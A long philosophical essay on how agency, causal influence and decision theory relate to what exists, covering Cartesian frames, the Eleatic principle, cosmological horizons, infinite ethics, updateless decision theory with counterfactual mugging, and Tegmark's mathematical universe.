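In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) takes the table as the basic object. A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent (the rows), a set E of options for the environment (the columns), and a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each pair of options a in A and e in E. The table for the lamp is a frame with Ann as the agent and Ben as the environment.

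For any set S of worlds:

- S is ensurable if some row lies wholly in S, meaning that there is an a in A with a · e in S for every e in E.
- S is preventable if some row lies wholly outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

The proposition that the lamp is lit is {v1}. Ann can't ensure it, because neither row lies wholly inside it, but she can prevent it, because the row for "off" lies wholly outside it. Of the sixteen sets of worlds, Ann can ensure seven but controls only {v1, v2} and {v3, v4}, where her own switch is on or off. One of the seven is the set of all four worlds, so Ann counts as able to ensure that there is a lamp, even though there is one whatever she does. Garrabrant's definition allows this because it has nothing like the second condition in stit theory.

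If Ann can see Ben's switch first, she has two more options: to match it or to do the opposite. These policies add the rows {v1, v4} and {v3, v2}. She now controls whether the switches match, but she still cannot ensure that the lamp lights, because it is dark whenever Ben's switch is off.

Garrabrant also says that an agent can observe S if, for any two options, there is a third that gives the same world as the first whenever the result is in S, and the same world as the second whenever it is not. Suppose Ann could observe, in this sense, whether the lamp is lit. She would then have the option "off if it is lit, on if it is dark". When Ben's switch is on, this option can't produce any world. If the lamp were lit, her switch would be off, which would make the lamp dark, and if it were dark, her switch would be on, which would light it.

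Garrabrant's general result is that each column must lie entirely inside or entirely outside an observable set. So no set is both observable and controllable, as long as the frame has at least one column. Heckerman and Shachter similarly hold that a decision-maker cannot observe a responsive variable before choosing.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present the theory to philosophers and describe ways of turning one frame into another. If Ben's switch is assumed to be on, the frame loses a column and Ann controls the lamp. If Ann instead commits to leaving her own switch off, the frame loses a row and she can't affect anything. If Ann and Ben act as a team, the frame has four rows and one column, and the team controls the lamp. Moving Ben's part of the decision back into the environment restores Ann's original frame.

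### A lamp that lights when the switches match

In the table, responsiveness depends on the worlds in a column, whereas ensuring and preventing depend on the worlds in a row. Suppose someone rewires the lamp to light only when the switches match, so that it is lit at v1 and v4. Each row then contains one lit world and one dark one, so Ann can neither ensure nor prevent light, and she never sees to it that the lamp is lit or that it is dark. But each column also contains one of each, so whatever the position of Ben's switch, Ann's determines whether the lamp is lit.

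| | Ann can see to it | Responsive to her decision | Ensurable | Preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's switch is on | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The original lamp is dark | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The original lamp is lit | no | yes | no | yes |
| The rewired lamp is lit | no | yes | no | no |
| Ben's switch is on | no | no | no | no |
| There is a lamp | no | no | yes | no |

Anything Ann can see to is also responsive to her decision. If every world in one row is in S and some world in the table is not, the column containing that other world also crosses the row, so it has worlds both inside and outside S. The converse is false, as the rewired lamp example shows.

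Responsiveness is the more useful notion for decision theory. If Ann wants the rewired lamp lit and is 80 per cent confident that Ben's switch is on, turning hers on gives a 0.8 chance of light and leaving it off gives 0.2, so she has a good reason to turn it on although she can't guarantee the result. If Ben were equally likely to choose either setting, the chance of light would be a half whatever she did, but the lamp would be just as responsive. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin, where winning depends on the bet in every state but the probability of winning is the same for either bet. Cartesian frames contain no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work.

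### Choosing the columns

To apply any of these definitions to a case, we first have to choose the columns. Garrabrant and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with the two possible contents of the opaque box as columns, so the agent has no influence over the contents. But if the predictor never makes a mistake, two of the table's four cells describe worlds that can't occur. We could instead draw a frame with one column, in which taking one box leads to the world with the million and taking both leads to the world with only the thousand. The agent then controls whether the million is in the box. Both tables are Cartesian frames, and the definition of "controllable" gives no reason to choose one over the other.

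Suzie's bet raises the same difficulty. P is the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that she lowers her hand. A frame needs a world in every cell, but if determinism is true, there is no lawful world where P is true and she raises her hand. A frame with P and its negation as columns must therefore include worlds that break the laws. If we leave those worlds out and use a single column, Suzie controls whether P is true, although P concerns the state of the world in 10 million BC. Stit theory avoids the case because under determinism its tree never branches, so nobody has more than one option.

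These theories therefore describe what an agent can influence once we have decided what to hold fixed, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what that should be. A later approach, mechanised causal graphs, represents the rule behind an agent's choice as a separate node. The 2021 paper on frames explicitly takes an agent's free choice among acts as its most basic notion.

### Why influence does not define existence

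In a Cartesian frame, the existence of something can be represented by the set of worlds where it exists. Garrabrant's example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is the set of worlds where woolly mammoths exist, and an agent that controls this set controls whether there are mammoths. The same method separates the two cases that the Kripke model did not distinguish. In both, c exists at w2 but not at w1. If b decides whether the ship leaves, the frame has two rows and one column, and b can control {w2}. If a storm settles it, b has only one row, the two worlds lie in separate columns, and b can neither ensure nor prevent {w2}.

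Conversely, the frame doesn't determine who exists. Suppose a cat lives in Ann's house at all four of the lamp's worlds, or that it lives there at v1 and doesn't exist at the other three. The rows, columns and ensurable sets are the same in both cases, so no definition that uses only these can determine whether the cat belongs to D(v2). The cells in stit theory don't determine this either. Heckerman and Shachter could add a variable for whether the cat exists, but they would have to supply its value for every act and state before asking whether it is responsive. Garrabrant's next framework, finite factored sets, which he discusses in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), has no basic notion of agency but still begins with a given set of possibilities.

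Garrabrant considers an agent's own existence using a frame with an extra column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row leads to the same world, m, in that column. Because every row contains m, the agent cannot ensure that it exists. It also controls no set of worlds, since control requires one row wholly inside the set and another wholly outside it. Assuming that there is no meteor removes the column and restores control. But the frame gives the agent options even at m, where there is no agent to take them. By Garrabrant's definition, the agent can also "observe" whether the meteor strikes.

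Belnap's theory similarly gives every agent a choice set at every moment. The set has a single cell when the agent has no real choice, which Belnap says is our situation when asleep. An agent not yet born would also have a single-cell choice set, so nonexistence cannot be defined as having no real choice.

A less direct definition would count a thing as existing for Ann if some fact about it depends on her decision. The lamp passes because she can affect whether it is lit, even though she can't affect whether there is a lamp. Ben's switch passes only if relational facts count, such as whether it is in the same position as hers. But then the departed crew exist for the archivist too, because whether they speak a language that has restored recordings at home depends on what the archivist does. Anything in the domain of the actual world could pass in this way. If relational facts don't count,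 Ben's switch doesn't exist for Ann, although she can't work out what her own switch will do without taking his into account.

In 1992 Belnap replaced moments that stretch across all of space with point events in a causal order. Müller describes the resulting theory, branching space-times, which comes closer to defining a world by causation. A history is a set of events, as large as possible, in which any two events lie in the causal past of some third. The theory therefore uses a common future to decide which things share a world, whereas Lewis used distance. Ann's choice and Ben's belong to one history because both can precede the lighting of the lamp, and they are causally independent because neither precedes the other.

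The definition works in the flat space-time of special relativity, but it gives the wrong result for the ship. New signals from the stopped ship and from home can each cover only 4.5 of the 12 billion light years between them, so they will never meet. No later event has both the archivist's act and the crew's present lives in its past. By Belnap's definition, no history contains both, which would wrongly make the crew's being alive incompatible with the archivist's restoring the recordings or funding the school. Müller says that work on connecting the theory with general relativity is only beginning, and this case suggests that the definition of a history would have to change. Even with a better definition, the causal order would only sort possible events into histories, and the theory would still have to assume the possible events themselves.

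## Causal connection as the test of existence, 2008 to 2021

What agents can influence does not settle what exists, but some philosophers have thought that a looser causal connection does. In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea suggests that anything with any power to change something else, or to be changed, really exists. *A Critique of Pure Existence* (Pet, 2020), a master's thesis at Leiden University, opens with this passage and defends the principle that "something exists if and only if it is causally connected to me."

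Philosophers now call this idea the Eleatic principle, after Plato's visitor. In *Can the Eleatic Principle be Justified?*, Mark Colyvan (1998) describes it as a test by which some philosophers accept only entities that can bring about changes in the world. He counts David Armstrong, Brian Ellis and Hartry Field among its supporters. Armstrong argued in 1978 that a realm of things in space and time certainly exists, since it includes our bodies. If someone posits further entities that never act on anything in that realm, he argued, we have no compelling reason to accept them, and Occam's razor (the advice not to assume more than one needs) is a reason not to. This argument gives a reason not to believe in such entities, but it does not show that there are none, or that existing consists in having effects.

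It also matters whether the test requires a causal connection to the speaker or to anything at all. One of Pet's examples is a large number of invisible balls that collide with one another in space but never with anything else. The balls exist by the standard of Plato's visitor, because each can push the others. Pet concludes that they do not exist, because none has any causal connection to us.

### Three tests and the distances they cover

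"Causally connected to me" can itself mean several things. In terms of the causal graphs used for the departed ship, there are three main candidates:

- The reach test: a thing exists if it is within my act's causal reach.
- The light-cone test: a thing exists if I can affect it or it can affect me, so that it lies downstream or upstream.
- The connection test: a thing exists if any path joins it to me.

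The light-cone test covers an act's future light cone and its past light cone, which contains every place and time from which a signal could have reached the act.

To apply these tests to distant things, we need to know how far influence can travel. According to Ord, light that set out at the Big Bang could never get further than 62.9 billion light years, measured in distances scaled to the present size of the universe. It could have covered 46.4 billion of these by now, which leaves 16.5 billion for light that sets out today.

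| Distance from Earth, in billions of light years | What lies within it |
|---|---|
| 16.5 | The affectable universe: places that a signal sent now could eventually reach |
| 46.4 | The observable universe: places whose earliest state could already have affected us |
| 62.9 | Places whose earliest state could ever affect someone who stays here |
| 79.4 | Places whose earliest state could ever affect someone who leaves here now |

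Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, or about one in twenty of the roughly 400 billion in the observable universe. The affectable radius shrinks by about one light year a year, so each year of delay puts one part in five billion of the affectable universe beyond our reach. In about 150 billion years, the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will be cut off from all others.

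Consider a galaxy 85 billion light years away. It lies beyond every limit in the table, so nothing we do now will ever meet an effect of anything that happens there. But an event halfway between us, soon after the Big Bang, could by now have affected both places, because each is only 42.5 billion light years from the midpoint. The galaxy shares an early cause with us and nothing more. The tests give these results:

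| | Reach test | Light-cone test | Connection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch of the ship, for the archivist | no | yes | yes |
| The ship's present crew, born on the voyage | no | no | yes |
| The galaxy 85 billion light years away | no | no | yes |
| A wholly separate universe | no | no | no |
| Numbers | no | no | no |

### Losing things over the horizon

The reach test excludes the entire past, including the launch, which is the archivist's main evidence that there ever was a crew. It also implies that things stop existing when they move out of reach.

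Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* illustrates the second problem with a single photon. Someone fires it towards an empty region between clusters of galaxies, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries it beyond any possible contact. If it then ceased to exist, its energy would vanish too, violating conservation of energy. Physicists would need an extra law for such disappearances, and when the photon disappeared would depend on where the person who fired it was.

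The commenter who held that existence is a relation answered that the photon stops existing *relative to* the person who fired it, not for everyone, and that whether it exists relative to anything else is "utterly irrelevant". This avoids the conflict with physics, because no energy disappears from the universe as a whole. But anyone who adds up the universe's energy has to include the photon, and so relies on a sense of existence in which the photon is still there.

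Relative existence is harder to accept when people are at stake. Suppose a long-lived civilisation is half a light year inside the affectable limit, and someone at home knows of a danger it will face in the extremely distant future, after a message could arrive. A warning will reach it if sent today but not if sent next year. On the reach test, if the people at home wait a year, the civilisation will no longer exist for them, so there will be nobody for the danger to harm. Waiting would then deal with the danger as well as the warning would. An act can affect who exists, as the launch did by leading to the crew, but waiting only leaves this civilisation unwarned.

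Another of Yudkowsky's readers saw no point in the dispute, because someone who believes that nothing exists outside their light cones will expect the same experiences as someone who doesn't. But the belief affects whether to launch Yudkowsky's colony ship, since launching it for the colonists' sake is a waste of effort if it vanishes on the way. A third reader imagined a machine that tortures a person in a sealed box for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside would ever notice a difference, yet the reader still cared whether it happened. The example shows that people care about more than their own future experiences. It isn't a counterexample to the reach test, because whoever programs the machine can affect what happens in the box.

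Yudkowsky believes in the photon because the simplest general laws that fit our observations, to which we give a high probability, imply that it continues to exist. He calls this belief in the *implied* invisible. Believing without evidence that the photon later hit a speck of dust would be belief in an *additional* invisible, and he thinks we should leave the probability of such things unchanged. A theory also doesn't become less simple by implying many unseen things. On the measures of simplicity he uses, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a probability of roughly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and a billion more galaxies obeying the same equations add nothing to its length. One commenter objected that a program simulating the universe must include the starting positions of its particles as well as the laws. The post allows for this only where the theory's predictions depend on the exact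 positions.

The archivist can infer from the laws that the ship's matter still exists somewhere, but not that anyone aboard is alive. A 90 per cent probability that the crew is alive has to come from what people at home know about similar ships and crews. The ship's crossing of the horizon gives the archivist no reason to change that probability.

### Chains of causes

Pet reports Colyvan's objection that Armstrong's principle implies that objects outside our light cone do not exist, when they definitely do. Under the light-cone test, the archivist can again count the launch as existing, but not the present crew.

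A defender might reply that the ship passes the test because people at home once saw it leave, and anything that has ever affected us counts as existing from then on. Pet gives this some support by arguing that things must last for a while to interact at all, so we should not ask whether a momentary stage of a thing exists by itself. But the reply does not help with people born on the ship. They would not exist by this standard, even though most of the atoms in their bodies may have left home with the ship and so would exist.

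Pet mentions another possible reply, that everything in the universe expanded from a single point and so is causally connected to everything else. But by Ord's figures, no single event since the Big Bang has had time to affect two galaxies that are now more than 92.8 billion light years apart (twice 46.4). These figures do not cover any earlier period of much faster expansion. Some cosmologists think there was such a period, and it could have given more distant regions a common cause.

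Pet's preferred answer is a chain of causal links, which needs no common cause. We are linked to things at the edge of our light cone, they are linked to things at the edge of theirs, and the chain can continue without limit. Pet also holds that every direct interaction runs both ways, citing Newton's third law, under which two bodies push on each other equally. Influence can be one-way only if something else carries it, as light carries information from a star to us without carrying anything back.

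The chain works because, unlike the other relations, being joined by any path is both symmetric and transitive. If a path joins x to y, it also joins y to x, and if one path joins x to y and another joins y to z, together they join x to z. Reach is transitive but not symmetric, since the archivist's act affects the recordings but their later condition does not affect the act. The light-cone relation is symmetric but not transitive, since it holds between the launch and the archivist and between the launch and the crew, but not between the archivist and the crew.

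A relation with both properties sorts things into separate groups, with paths between all the members of a group and none leading out. Although Pet's principle still contains the word "me", two speakers in the same group who apply the connection test will therefore agree about what exists, wherever and whenever they live. This is a great improvement on the reach test.

### Isolated things and numbers

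Under the connection test, whether a claim of existence is correct depends on who makes it, if there is more than one group. Suppose that some of Pet's invisible balls are large enough to have inhabitants. If the inhabitants adopt the test, they will say that they exist and we do not, and by their test they will be right. "Exists" then works much as "actual" does on Lewis's account, where the people in each isolated world apply the word correctly to themselves. But Lewis also had a wider sense of existence in which he could say there were other worlds. Pet rejects the idea of a "God's Eye point of view" from which one could compare the groups.

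Pet accepts that even the slightest possibility of interacting with one of the balls would make all of them real. If one ball had ever struck a particle from our surroundings, paths would lead from us through that ball to every other ball it had touched, and from those to the rest. Without that collision, none of them would exist. It seems strange that one collision could make so much difference to balls that were already moving and hitting each other.

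In Pet's view, counterexamples cannot refute a principle of this sort, because it determines what counts as existing, just as principles of arithmetic determine which sums are correct. Pet grants that the principle's wording is partly arbitrary, and so also defends it on its merits. Anyone who claims that some new thing exists learns from the principle that they have to provide a causal link from the thing to us. This is good advice for someone who claims to have discovered a particle. But a supporter of a different principle could also say that theirs determines what exists, so no counterexample can refute it. We then have to choose between the principles, and judgements about cases like the balls seem relevant to that choice.

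Armstrong was glad to do without numbers, which he listed with timeless propositions and possible worlds as unnecessary additions to the natural world. Pet would first ask what someone means by a number, and would accept numbers only in a sense that gives them a causal link to us. But science appears to need numbers. *New Eleaticism* argues that some good scientific explanations are not causal, and that a follower of the Eleatic principle should accept whatever has explanatory power. For example, an archivist can explain why 23 recordings cannot be divided equally among three shelves by pointing out that 23 is not a multiple of three, although the number 23 doesn't do anything to the recordings. Someone who rejects numbers can reply that facts about recordings and shelves alone could provide the same explanation, at greater length.

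Leaving out possible worlds would affect a theory of choice more, because expected utility calculations include states that do not obtain. A follower of Armstrong can treat these states as descriptions that nothing fits, but still has to calculate with them.

### Which claims can be true or false

In posts from 2012, Yudkowsky applies a causal test to claims. He wanted a rule that would exclude meaningless statements without excluding anything that might turn out to be true. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he rejects the idea that a meaningful claim must make a difference to someone's experience. Nobody could check whether particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003, but the claim that they did is false, not meaningless. He also rejects the idea that a meaningful claim must describe some arrangement of atoms, because that would have ruled out quantum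 mechanics in advance.

He then suggests that one might claim a universe is "a connected fabric of causes and effects". On this view, a statement can be true or false of our universe only if it concerns things we can find by tracing causal links from ourselves. The Sun makes plants grow and sends light into the eyes of the person eating them, so the Sun, the plants and the person belong to one fabric. By contrast, suppose critics call a novelist "post-utopian" whenever they find "colonial alienation" in the novels, and vice versa, but neither label is linked to anything else. Calling the novelist post-utopian would then be neither true nor false. Because the links can run in either direction, the rule appears to allow the theory that brains produce consciousness but consciousness has no effects. A strict Eleatic test, which requires a thing to bring about changes, would rule out that kind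 of consciousness.

The causal view is more plausible as a rule about claims than as a definition of existence, since a causal graph does not show which things exist. In the graph for the ship, the node C has the value 1 if the present crew exist and 0 if the ship broke up before their birth. The graph contains the path from C through the launch to the archivist in both cases. That path may explain why "the crew exist" can be true or false, but the claim is true only if C is 1. If a path to the archivist were enough for existence, the crew would exist in both columns of the archivist's table, and funding the school would be certain to yield 10.

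A defender of the connection test could say that only real things, not variables, have causal connections. If the ship broke up, there is no crew to have them. This gives the right answer, but to apply the test at a world we must first know whether the crew exist there, which is what E!x expresses.

Even as a rule about claims, the causal view conflicts with Yudkowsky's earlier argument about the photon. Suppose the simplest laws that fit our observations implied that another spacetime existed with no causal link to ours. The 2008 argument would have us believe in it because well-tested laws imply it, but under the 2012 rule the claim that it exists can be neither true nor false. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar objection, that it seems meaningful to say there are universes that never interact with ours. Under the rule, an archivist whose physical theory predicted speakers of the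 lost language in such a place could not give their existence any probability, however well the theory explained what physicists observe.

### Universes without a causal order

Other readers of *The Fabric of Real Things* doubted that causes are part of the world. Statisticians work out causal graphs from probabilities, and Yudkowsky regards probabilities as degrees of belief. Causation might then be a tool for observers with limited knowledge, which an omniscient being would not need because it would already know everything that was going to happen. If so, a causal test would make existence depend on how observers with limited knowledge describe the world. One reply was that even an omniscient being could find causal structure in the laws of physics, because they are local, meaning that what happens at a point depends only on what was happening close by just before.

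A commenter also pointed out that the most basic laws of physics have no preferred direction in time, so they do not distinguish causes from effects. This is a serious problem for the reach test, which depends on the direction of the causal arrows, but a less serious one for the connection test, which ignores their direction.

Laws do not have to be local either. One commenter described a universe governed by elliptic differential equations, in which changing the conditions at one place on the boundary changes the solution everywhere at once. Everything in it would depend on everything else, so nobody could draw a useful causal graph with only a few arrows. The commenter was not sure that such a universe could contain agents, but thought we could still imagine it from outside.

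Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* uses the example of the Time-Turner, a device in the Harry Potter novels that sends people back in time but never lets them change what happened. The state of the world at eight o'clock depends on who arrives from nine o'clock, and the state at nine depends on the state at eight. A causal graph in the usual sense cannot contain such a loop.

Yudkowsky uses a small model to show what this does to the idea of a law. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its own state and those of its eight neighbours determine its state at the next tick. On a four-by-four grid that lasts for three ticks, a whole history consists of 48 states, and the first 16 determine the rest. Yudkowsky then changes the rules so that one cell takes its state on the second tick from its own state on the third. The states can no longer be computed in order, but a computer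 could go through all 2⁴⁸ histories, about 281 trillion, and keep those that obey the rules. From the same starting position, the rules allow one history in which the cell is dead on the second tick and another in which it is alive. This universe has a logical description but no causal one, because nothing in it explains why one of these histories happens and not the other.

Yudkowsky did not know whether people in a much larger universe of this sort would have real experiences. He found it suggestive that our universe is causal, since most mathematically describable structures are not, and he guessed that perhaps only causal universes can be real. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single universe, which had to be suitable for observers. He also warned against giving the alternatives a probability of exactly zero, because no amount of evidence could then raise it. Someone certain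 that reality was a finite causal graph, for example, could never have accepted the continuous space of modern physics.

The warning also applies to defining existence by causal order. If "real" *meant* "part of a universe without causal loops", a universe with loops would by definition have zero probability of being real, and finding a working Time-Turner could not change that. The connection test does not have this problem, because a path can join two things whether or not their universe has loops.

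### Counting only what one can change

Someone can accept that unreachable people exist and still hold that an agent should count only what the agent can affect. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) examines this rule as a possible answer to a problem about infinite worlds. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. An act can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which does not change an infinite quantity. Theories that judge acts by the total value of the world therefore seem to imply that no act is better than any other.

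Under what Bostrom calls the causal approach, we judge an act by the value of the changes it causes. He imagines an endless line of people whose well-being alternates between 1 and −1. An agent can raise one person from 1 to 2 or leave everyone as they are.

| | Well-being along the line |
|---|---|
| Help | …, 1, −1, 1, −1, 2, −1, 1, −1, 1, … |
| Do nothing | …, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, … |

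Neither line has a well-defined total, so the totals give no reason to help. But helping causes a change worth 1, so on the causal approach the agent should help. Bostrom thinks this is a drawback for people who wanted to judge acts by the value of the whole world, since they now have to say that one should do good even when it does not make the world better.

Bostrom argues that even if the affectable universe appears to contain only 20 billion galaxies, we cannot be certain of the physics, so we cannot be certain that the changes an act causes are finite. If there is even a tiny probability that an act would change infinitely many lives, each by at least some minimum amount, the expected value of the changes is undefined. One might ignore such remote possibilities in practice, but *On infinite ethics* points out that infinities would still matter in theory.

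Bostrom also considers counting only what happens inside the agent's future light cone, even if influence can travel faster than light. He thinks this is clearly wrong, because if we could help or harm people outside the cone, it would matter whether we did. The restriction also might not solve the problem, since in some cosmological models the future light cone contains infinitely many lives.

The causal approach may not be needed for the simple case. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, whose work Bostrom discusses, compare infinite worlds without using their totals. Roughly, one world is better than another if it has more value in every large enough finite collection of people. In Bostrom's example, any finite collection that includes the person who can be helped has 1 more unit of value if the agent helps. Helping therefore makes the world better, even when everyone is counted. Tarsney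 and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many views of this type let an agent who can affect only a finite part of the universe reason as if only that part existed. They agree with Bostrom that improbable cases with infinite effects remain unsolved.

Reasoning in this way is safe when the value of what one can affect and the value of what one can't simply add up. Suppose the utility of act a in state s is

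U(a, s) = N(a) + G(s),

where N(a) is the value of what happens nearby and G(s) is the value of what happens out of reach. If the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act, the expected value of G(s) is the same for every act, so it makes no difference to which act is best. If the archivist also valued the happiness of a surviving crew at 1,000, for instance, this would add 1,000p to both options and change nothing.

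The archivist's original problem differs because the value of restoring the recordings depends on whether the language is alive on the ship. Restoring them adds 8 if it isn't and nothing if it is, so the expected value is 8(1 − p), while funding the school adds 2 in either case. An archivist who counts only changes should therefore fund the school when p is greater than 0.75, as before. An archivist who left the crew out of the calculation would never fund the school. The archivist still needs a probability that the crew exist to work out what an act at home would change.

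## Updateless decision theory: caring about worlds without asking whether they exist

The probability p represents the archivist's uncertainty about which column of the table contains the actual world. An agent that follows updateless decision theory has preferences about what happens in many worlds and doesn't need to ask which one is actual. It works out what difference each possible choice would make in all of them, then makes the choice with the best combined result.

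### Worlds as programs

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision procedure of an AI system. This procedure is a program, S. Its input X contains everything the system remembers and perceives, and its output Y is the decision. A world is also a program, and running it produces everything that happens there. Some worlds contain the AI system, so the programs for those worlds run S along the way. S chooses in four steps:

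1. S starts with a list of the world-programs it cares about: P1, P2, P3 and so on. The complete record of what happens when P1 runs is its execution history, E1.
2. A utility function U gives a number to each list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.
3. For each possible output Y, S estimates how probable each list of histories is on the supposition that S returns Y when given X. Call this probability P_Y.
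4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility, Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩), summed over the lists of histories.

The third step looks for logical consequences, which need not be causal effects. If P1 runs S on X, S's output appears in P1's history. P2 might contain a different program that always gives the same output as S, such as a predictor's model of the agent. P2's history then also depends on what S returns, even if the two programs share no code and neither acts on the other. This logical dependence plays the role that causal dependence plays in Lewis's theory.

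No real agent can work out every logical consequence of its choices, so Dai assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. Dai leaves open how this intuition would work and how to translate what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs.

The archivist's choice involves two programs. In P1 the crew exist, and in P2 the ship broke up. Both run the archivist's decision procedure on the same input, since conditions at home are the same in both. If the archivist cares about each world separately, with weights p and 1 − p, funding the school is worth 2 + 8p and restoring the recordings is worth 8, as before. Such preferences amount to a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

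But U can also be about the list as a whole. Suppose the archivist assigns 8 to the language surviving in at least one of the two programs, and 2 to someone funding the school in at least one. Funding the school is then worth 10, because the crew keep the language alive in P1 anyway. Restoring the recordings is worth 8. Neither value depends on the weight p. On Lewis's view these preferences made the two acts equally good. Here the acts differ in value because the same procedure runs in both programs, so either both archivists fund the school or neither does.

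### Observing without updating

An ordinary agent responds to an observation by discarding the worlds that the observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest, but S never does this. If a program does not run S on X, and contains nothing that depends logically on what S returns for X, its history is the same for every output, so the program can't affect the choice.

Usually this leads to the same decisions as updating. In an example of Dai's, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw S must give a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the first ball was red. What S says next matters only in the orders of drawing that begin with red, which are half of the total, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of those. If S answers q, its expected score from this prediction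 is

½ · [4/9 · log q + 5/9 · log(1 − q)],

which is highest at q = 4/9. An agent that updates drops the factor of ½ and arrives at the same answer.

Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, which can fail when outputs have to fit together. For example, S might run in two rooms, with the room number as its input, and win a prize only if it returns A in one room and B in the other. Reasoning about each room separately, it could easily return A in both. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for Dai's corrected version, which chooses a whole input-output mapping f, or in other words a policy:

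EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over the lists of histories E.

M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent implements the policy f. The agent finds the best f once and then looks up the output for the input it receives. One such policy is "A in room 1, B in room 2", which wins the prize.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updating matters when something in a world the agent has ruled out depends on what the agent does now. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a completely honest and accurate predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent learns this only when Omega appears, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

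| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent already knows the relevant fact, so paying is evidence only of a $100 loss.

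Under updateless decision theory, the right choice is to pay. S's output when asked determines both whether it pays in the tails world and what Omega forecasts in the heads world. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post on the same forum, points out that the two worlds have equal weight by assumption, and that learning which one you are in changes neither the weights nor how the worlds depend on S's output.

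Before the toss, anyone would be glad to sign a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing to pay. Nesov observes that the agent never had the chance, so only its way of reasoning can commit it to paying. This explains why it is good to be *disposed* to pay, but someone who has seen the coin can agree and still ask what they would get for their $100. The case for updateless theory is stronger for an agent that can rewrite its own program. An agent that updates and expects problems like this one has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't update. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time instead of changing themselves in this way, and sketches results for several versions of updateless theory.

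The advice to pay also depends on the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q the prior probability of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33 per cent. An updateless agent has to keep using q even after meeting Omega, whereas an agent that updates could then ignore No-mega.

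In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Omega comes back a week later with the same request, based on the *same* toss. The prior still gives heads and tails a half each, so the calculation has not changed. If this happened every week for a year, the agent would pay $5,200 because it would have received $520,000 had the coin landed heads. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much the agent cares about the world where it did.

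Caring about the heads world would be easier if it existed. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 exposition, reduces the theory to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. One motivation it lists is the view that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. If so, the agent's $100 gets somebody in another universe $10,000. But Nesov's post adds that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of quantum mechanics. Anyone who would still pay needs another reason to give weight to the heads world.

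### All mathematical structures

In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that many more worlds exist than quantum mechanics provides. He defines a mathematical structure as a set of abstract entities with relations between them. One of the simplest has two elements, 0 and 1, with 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Renaming the elements doesn't change the structure, because they have no properties apart from these relations.

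Tegmark argues that if physical reality is completely independent of humans, a complete description of it cannot rely on human concepts such as "particle". That leaves only entities and relations, so he concludes that our universe *is* a mathematical structure. It would then be strange for only some structures to exist physically, with nothing to explain the difference, so he proposes that they all do. He compares his view to Lewis's modal realism.

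He calls this collection the Level IV multiverse. Level I consists of distant regions of our own space. He estimates that one of them, about 10^(10^29) metres away, contains an exact copy of you. In Level II, regions differ in their physical constants, and Level III consists of the branches of quantum mechanics. Level IV adds universes with different equations. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) argues that there can be no Level V, because a collection of mathematical structures is just another mathematical structure.

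The first three levels belong to a single structure, so even regions that can never exchange a signal are related within it. Separate Level IV universes are not related to one another, and an observer inside one wouldn't notice if the others were missing. No causal path connects them to us, so by the connection test they don't exist.

The weakest step in Tegmark's argument is the move from a description to the thing described. A universe might *have* a certain structure and also be made of something. Tegmark replies that this extra ingredient would have no observable effects, but he can hardly object to it on those grounds when he already believes in universes nobody can observe.

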